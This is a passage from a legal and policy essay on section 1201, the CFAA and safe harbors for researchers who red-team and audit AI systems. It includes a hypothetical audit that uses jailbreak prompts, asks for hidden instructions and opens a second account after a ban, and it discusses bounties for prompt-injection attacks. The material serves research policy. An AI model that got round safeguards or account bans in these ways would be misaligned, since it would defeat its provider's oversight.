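Perlmutter's interpretation does not bind a court. The final rule from the Library of Congress refers readers to her recommendation for the full analysis, which gives it some official weight. But since the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves, even when an agency has offered a reasonable reading. A researcher sued under section 1201 could cite her analysis as persuasive, along with the court decisions she relied on. A university lawyer deciding whether to approve a project would find it useful for the same reason.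 Her analysis offers no protection if the provider sues for breach of contract or closes the researcher's account.

### The constitutional challenge

In July 2016, about three weeks after the Sandvig suit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the Justice Department to have section 1201 struck down. It sued on behalf of Matthew Green, a computer security professor at Johns Hopkins University who wanted to study and write about security systems, and Andrew Huang, an electronics engineer who wanted to sell a device for editing copy-protected video. They argued that section 1201 violated the First Amendment by preventing people from using works in protected speech, and that the triennial rulemaking required them to ask the government for permission to speak.

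In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in 2022 to block enforcement against the plaintiffs while the case continued. The government had by then conceded that Green's planned book would not violate the statute. In August 2024 the same court rejected the challenge to the law as a whole. It reasoned that section 1201 regulates the act of breaking a digital lock, which often has nothing to do with speech, and that the plaintiffs had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to invalidate the law. A researcher can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to a particular project, but would probably have to do so while facing a lawsuit or a credible threat of one.

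### Could anti-scraping tools count as locks?

Recent lawsuits over scraping could widen section 1201's reach. In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search engines, and other companies, including the AI search firm Perplexity. Reddit alleged that they had evaded Google's defenses to collect Reddit posts from search results. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, alleging that it had circumvented SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a request comes from a person's browser or a bot before returning results.

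The argument is stronger than the one about rate limits. A browser that has to solve a hidden test before it receives a page is arguably applying "information, or a process". Older decisions also support this view. In 2007 a federal judge in California found that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, was probably an access control. In its 2010 decision the Ninth Circuit said the same of software that kept bots out of the online game World of Warcraft, at least for the images and sounds the game's server produced during play.

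In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a section 1201 claim that Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI for ignoring the publisher's robots.txt file. The file is only a request to stay away and does nothing to stop a bot, so the judge found that it did not control access.

If courts accept Google's theory, a site could turn a ban on scraping into a copyright claim by putting a bot test in front of pages that contain copyrighted material. That would undo some of the benefit of the narrow reading of the CFAA. The team in Case A uses its own passwords, so it does not circumvent the login, but it should not write software to defeat a CAPTCHA. Having a team member solve the CAPTCHA by hand would be slower for 1,000 profiles but much safer, because that is how the test is meant to be passed.

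### The rulemaking now open

Supporters of an AI exemption could try again in the tenth rulemaking, which opened in June 2026. Petitions were due on 24 August, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). In its notice of 28 October, the Office said it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. That exemption drew serious opposition, so it will go through the full process.

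The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemption for good-faith security research, so that exemption is on course to continue until October 2030. Renewal would keep the current wording, which does not cover research on bias or harmful output.

The Office has grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. New exemptions would take effect in October 2027.

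### The answer in Case B

The auditor in Case B probably does not violate section 1201. They pay for an account, log in with a valid password and type prompts into the box provided. The salary questions are ordinary use. The legality of trying to get past the model's refusals is less certain, because courts have not supported Perlmutter's view of jailbreak prompts as much as her view of passwords. Asking the model to reveal its hidden instructions would add risk, given the NTIA's position.

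Opening a second account after the suspension is the auditor's riskiest step under the CFAA, but one of the safer ones under section 1201, because logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even if the platform has banned the user.

Testing a model stored on a device can be riskier, even if the auditor owns the device. Suppose a phone app contains an encrypted model that suggests replies to messages, and the auditor extracts the key and decrypts the model to test it for bias. Section 1201 lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention. The auditor could argue that copyright does not protect a model's weights, but that question is unsettled. The same encryption may also cover ordinary program code, which copyright does protect.

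The security exemption would cover this work if the auditor were looking only for security flaws and met the other conditions, but it probably does not cover a search for bias. The 2024 denial is of little help either, because Perlmutter analyzed only online services and found too little evidence about devices to consider them. To avoid the problem, an auditor can type test messages into the app and record its suggestions without decrypting anything, or study a model whose developer publishes the weights without a lock. Results from the published model may not hold for a version that another company has modified for its own product.

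## Safe harbors: promises and laws to protect good-faith researchers

A safe harbor protects good-faith research that meets stated conditions. Before relying on one, a researcher needs to know who can use it, which acts it covers and what it requires. Usually the researcher must report flaws to the company, respect other people's privacy and do no more harm than the test needs. The protection is much weaker if the company under test is the only judge of good faith. A legal safe harbor protects the researcher from lawsuits by the company, while a technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account from suspension.

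A safe harbor helps only people who meet its terms, but it can excuse conduct that breaks a law or a contract. By contrast, Judge Bates's narrow reading of the CFAA in the Sandvig case applies to anyone who opens a false profile, whatever their motive. A safe harbor does not give researchers a right of access, which would oblige a company to let them in or give them data.

### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed both kinds of protection for AI research. It reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several already promised not to sue security researchers, but these promises mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Only OpenAI,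 Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a way to appeal a suspension.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but described the case of Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts and blocked the credit cards and email addresses used to open them. Southen co-wrote the paper, and much of its other evidence came from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues. This evidence is enough to show that companies suspend researchers, but not to estimate how often.

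An account suspension can do more damage than the threat of a lawsuit. The company can impose one at almost no expense, and the researcher may need the same account for unrelated work. According to the paper, some researchers therefore chose milder tests, while others preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account.

In the proposed legal safe harbor, the company promises not to bring section 1201 claims, treats the research as authorized under the CFAA and waives any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sues, the company makes it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, the researcher tests only the systems the company has listed, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who comes across other people's data has to stop, report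 it and delete any copies. The protection depends on what the researcher did rather than on credentials, and the company isn't the sole judge.

The technical safe harbor is harder to design because a provider has to distinguish researchers from attackers who type similar prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested two methods. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the provider could suspend accounts first, then offer appeals with published criteria and reinstate anyone whose research turned out to be legitimate.

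### From proposal to policy

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors still found the scope ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

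Longpre and others returned to the problem in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard reports for AI flaws, broad disclosure programs with legal safe harbors, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A researcher who reports a flaw to the wrong place can fail to meet a condition of the safe harbor.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that many researchers did not know which ones existed or applied. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Only one channel gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to generate or possess even for research. The paper also introduced a single form that can send the same report to several developers.

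*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considered both independent researchers and auditors whom companies invite in and give confidential information. These invited auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine, and might fear a lawsuit if a critical report hurt a company's share price. The paper recommended protecting people from lawsuits and suspensions if they follow disclosed rules and report responsibly, and settling any dispute about their conduct afterwards.

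Brundage and colleagues also opposed blanket immunity for auditors because it could create a liability gap. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a model's safeguards and the model then helps someone commit a crime. If the law shielded the auditor and also treated the audit as a defense for the developer, the victims might have no one to sue.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* provides standard wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in AI systems they own or control. This is broader than the security research protected by the Justice Department's policy. A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing its technical protections, and to exempt the research from terms of service that would interfere with it.

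The researcher has to avoid harm, report the research to the company while its program is active, and use the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. A researcher may lose the safe harbor's protection by demanding payment for findings, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data or copying a model to build a competitor. The statement doesn't expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open. A researcher could argue that a company that has waived its terms can't enforce them by suspending the account, but the waiver applies only "on a limited basis".

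The statement does not specify who decides whether research was in good faith. In its guidance, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should look to accepted research practice. That is better than leaving the decision to the company, but HackerOne has not appointed an arbitrator.

HackerOne (2026) announced the framework in January without naming any company that had adopted it. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbor field is blank in the 7 May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bounty program. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when the technology reporter Derek Johnson asked for comment for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

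### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public program that pays for reports of some safety problems, even if they are not security flaws. The program covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading an account ban. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to harm. OpenAI also runs private programs for particular dangers. Researchers must apply to join the one on biological risks and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement.

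Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks by email but does not clearly protect the testing that finds them. The company promises not to sue people who follow its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, and it alone decides whether they have. The policy excludes red teaming and problems with a model's answers. The bounty rules of May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks and harmful output.

Anthropic's rules are designed for finding security flaws, not for measuring how a model behaves. Under these rules, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it exists, and they may not keep the data they collect. One successful jailbreak would prove that Case B's chatbot has a weakness, but the auditor needs all 1,000 attempts to calculate the 4 percent success rate. The auditor also has to keep the answers so that others can check the result.

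### What a company cannot promise

A company's safe-harbor promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but it can make a prosecution much harder. Both the CFAA and section 1201 depend on authorization, so the owner's written permission helps show that no crime took place. That permission covers only the owner's own property, so if a hiring site runs on another company's model, an auditor may need permission from both.

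A company's promise doesn't stop other people from suing. GitHub, which hosts software code, partly addresses this in its bounty program. Before sharing even non-identifying information from a report with another affected company, it gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. A chatbot provider could do the same when a flaw affects several models.

A company can also change its policy. Anthropic may do so at any time, and although flaws already reported stay under the old terms, a researcher halfway through a test has no such assurance. They might persuade a court to enforce a promise they had relied on, but they would have to pay for a lawsuit first.

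### Protection by statute

Congress could give researchers protection that a company can't withdraw. Consumer Reports proposed amending the federal statutes to protect audits in the public interest. An amendment would bind prosecutors and courts as well as companies. But if it changed only the CFAA and section 1201, a company could still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

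The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have gone further. Its safe harbor would have blocked both civil claims and criminal liability for research and journalism on large social media platforms. It would have covered scraping, data donated by users, and accounts created for research. Researchers would have had to protect users' privacy and avoid misleading users or burdening the platform. Congress did not pass either version.

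Case A's fake profiles come close to what this bill would have protected, especially because the team labels them as fake. But the bill was written for sites where people mainly look at content posted by other users. LinkedIn might qualify, while a site that only matches résumés to jobs might not. The chatbot in Case B almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because its answers come from a model rather than from other users.

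More recent bills have focused on what AI developers must do. In August 2026, disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They mostly require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offense for researchers or contains a safe harbor for them.

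The review covered people who use AI models to find security flaws in other systems, which is a different kind of research from the audits in Cases A and B. A developer required to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks may block these people too, since their prompts can look like an attacker's. The project acknowledged that this was an inference, and that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. It suggested copying Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which excludes authorized testing. That would help someone hired to test a bank's network but would do little for an auditor whose own access is in dispute.

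The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also has no provision for security research, according to the same review. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. Courts might read this as also barring states from requiring developers to tolerate outside testing.

### The European code

The European Union has come closer to the combined protection Longpre and colleagues proposed. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined.

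The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits companies that sign it not to take legal or technical action against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

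The promise comes with a commitment to give some evaluators, chosen by published criteria, free access to the company's most advanced models after release. An auditor who just opens an account, as in Case B, probably can't claim the protection. Still, the code shows that large developers are willing to accept limits on both lawsuits and suspensions when they know who is doing the testing.

### Objections

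Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. This is not a serious problem for a legal safe harbor, which limits when the company may sue, because a court can examine what the person did and deny protection to anyone who broke the conditions. The objection is much stronger against a technical safe harbor, because the person may already have the instructions by the time an appeals panel has reviewed the case. Providers therefore have good reason to require advance vetting for the most dangerous tests, but much less reason to require it for a test of salary advice.

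AI companies also worry about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), Johnson reported that copying campaigns use hundreds of resold accounts and false identities to send thousands or millions of prompts. The auditor in Case B plans to send 3,000 prompts and opens a second account after a ban, so a provider might mistake the test for a small copying operation. HackerOne excludes the copying of a model to build a competing product, but a provider can't see how someone intends to use the answers. An auditor could reduce the suspicion by declaring the number of prompts in advance and using a single account. The bipartisan bill would have a federal standards agency define a distillation attack, and that definition could exclude audits.

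Privacy matters more in some audits than in others. Case B uses invented job applicants, although a model may occasionally reproduce a real person's details from its training data. A scraper on a social network could collect information about thousands of people who never agreed to take part. Requiring researchers to delete such data would reduce the harm, but could also remove evidence needed to check their findings. A sensible compromise would let them keep that evidence after removing names and other identifying details. Facebook cited privacy when it closed the New York University team's accounts, so someone other than the company should decide whether a privacy objection is justified.

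Researchers have the opposite worry, that companies may protect only the critics they like. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's access programs. Universities could vet applicants instead, but the company might still choose which universities take part. Longpre and colleagues proposed letting the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, help choose the universities. A safe harbor from lawsuits would avoid much of this problem if it were based on researchers' conduct. Protection from suspensions would probably still require some selection of researchers, at least for dangerous tests.

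### HackerOne's conditions applied to Case B

If the provider in Case B had adopted HackerOne's statement and included its chatbot in the program, the bias test and the red teaming would have fared differently.

| Condition | Salary questions | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The adopting company owns or controls the system | Pass | Pass |
| The test looks for a flaw or unintended outcome | Pass | Pass |
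| The design avoids harm | Pass, since the applicants are invented | Pass if the auditor keeps dangerous answers secure |
| The findings mainly serve the safety or security of the system or its users | Doubtful | Pass |
| The auditor reports the research while the program is active | Fail until the auditor reports | Fail until the auditor reports |
| No extortion, needless damage or copying for a competing product | Pass | Pass |

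The entry is doubtful because HackerOne's definition refers to "users". An employer uses the chatbot to decide what salary to offer, but a biased answer harms the applicant, who may never have used it. The auditor could argue that fixing the bias makes the system safer, or that it protects employers from discrimination claims. A company eager to avoid embarrassment could reply that fairness to applicants isn't user safety. HackerOne could remove the doubt by adding other people affected by the system to its definition.

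The auditor can satisfy the reporting condition by sending the company both sets of results while the program is still running. The second account is a bigger problem. The auditor could argue that the company had already authorized the research and waived the terms that forbade another account. The company could answer that the suspension withdrew the auditor's permission and that the waiver was limited. HackerOne tells researchers to ask before doing anything the policy doesn't address, and the auditor didn't ask.

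The technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed would let the auditor appeal and get the original account back if the research was legitimate. Under HackerOne's statement, the auditor can also ask for the account back, but the company has not promised to restore it.
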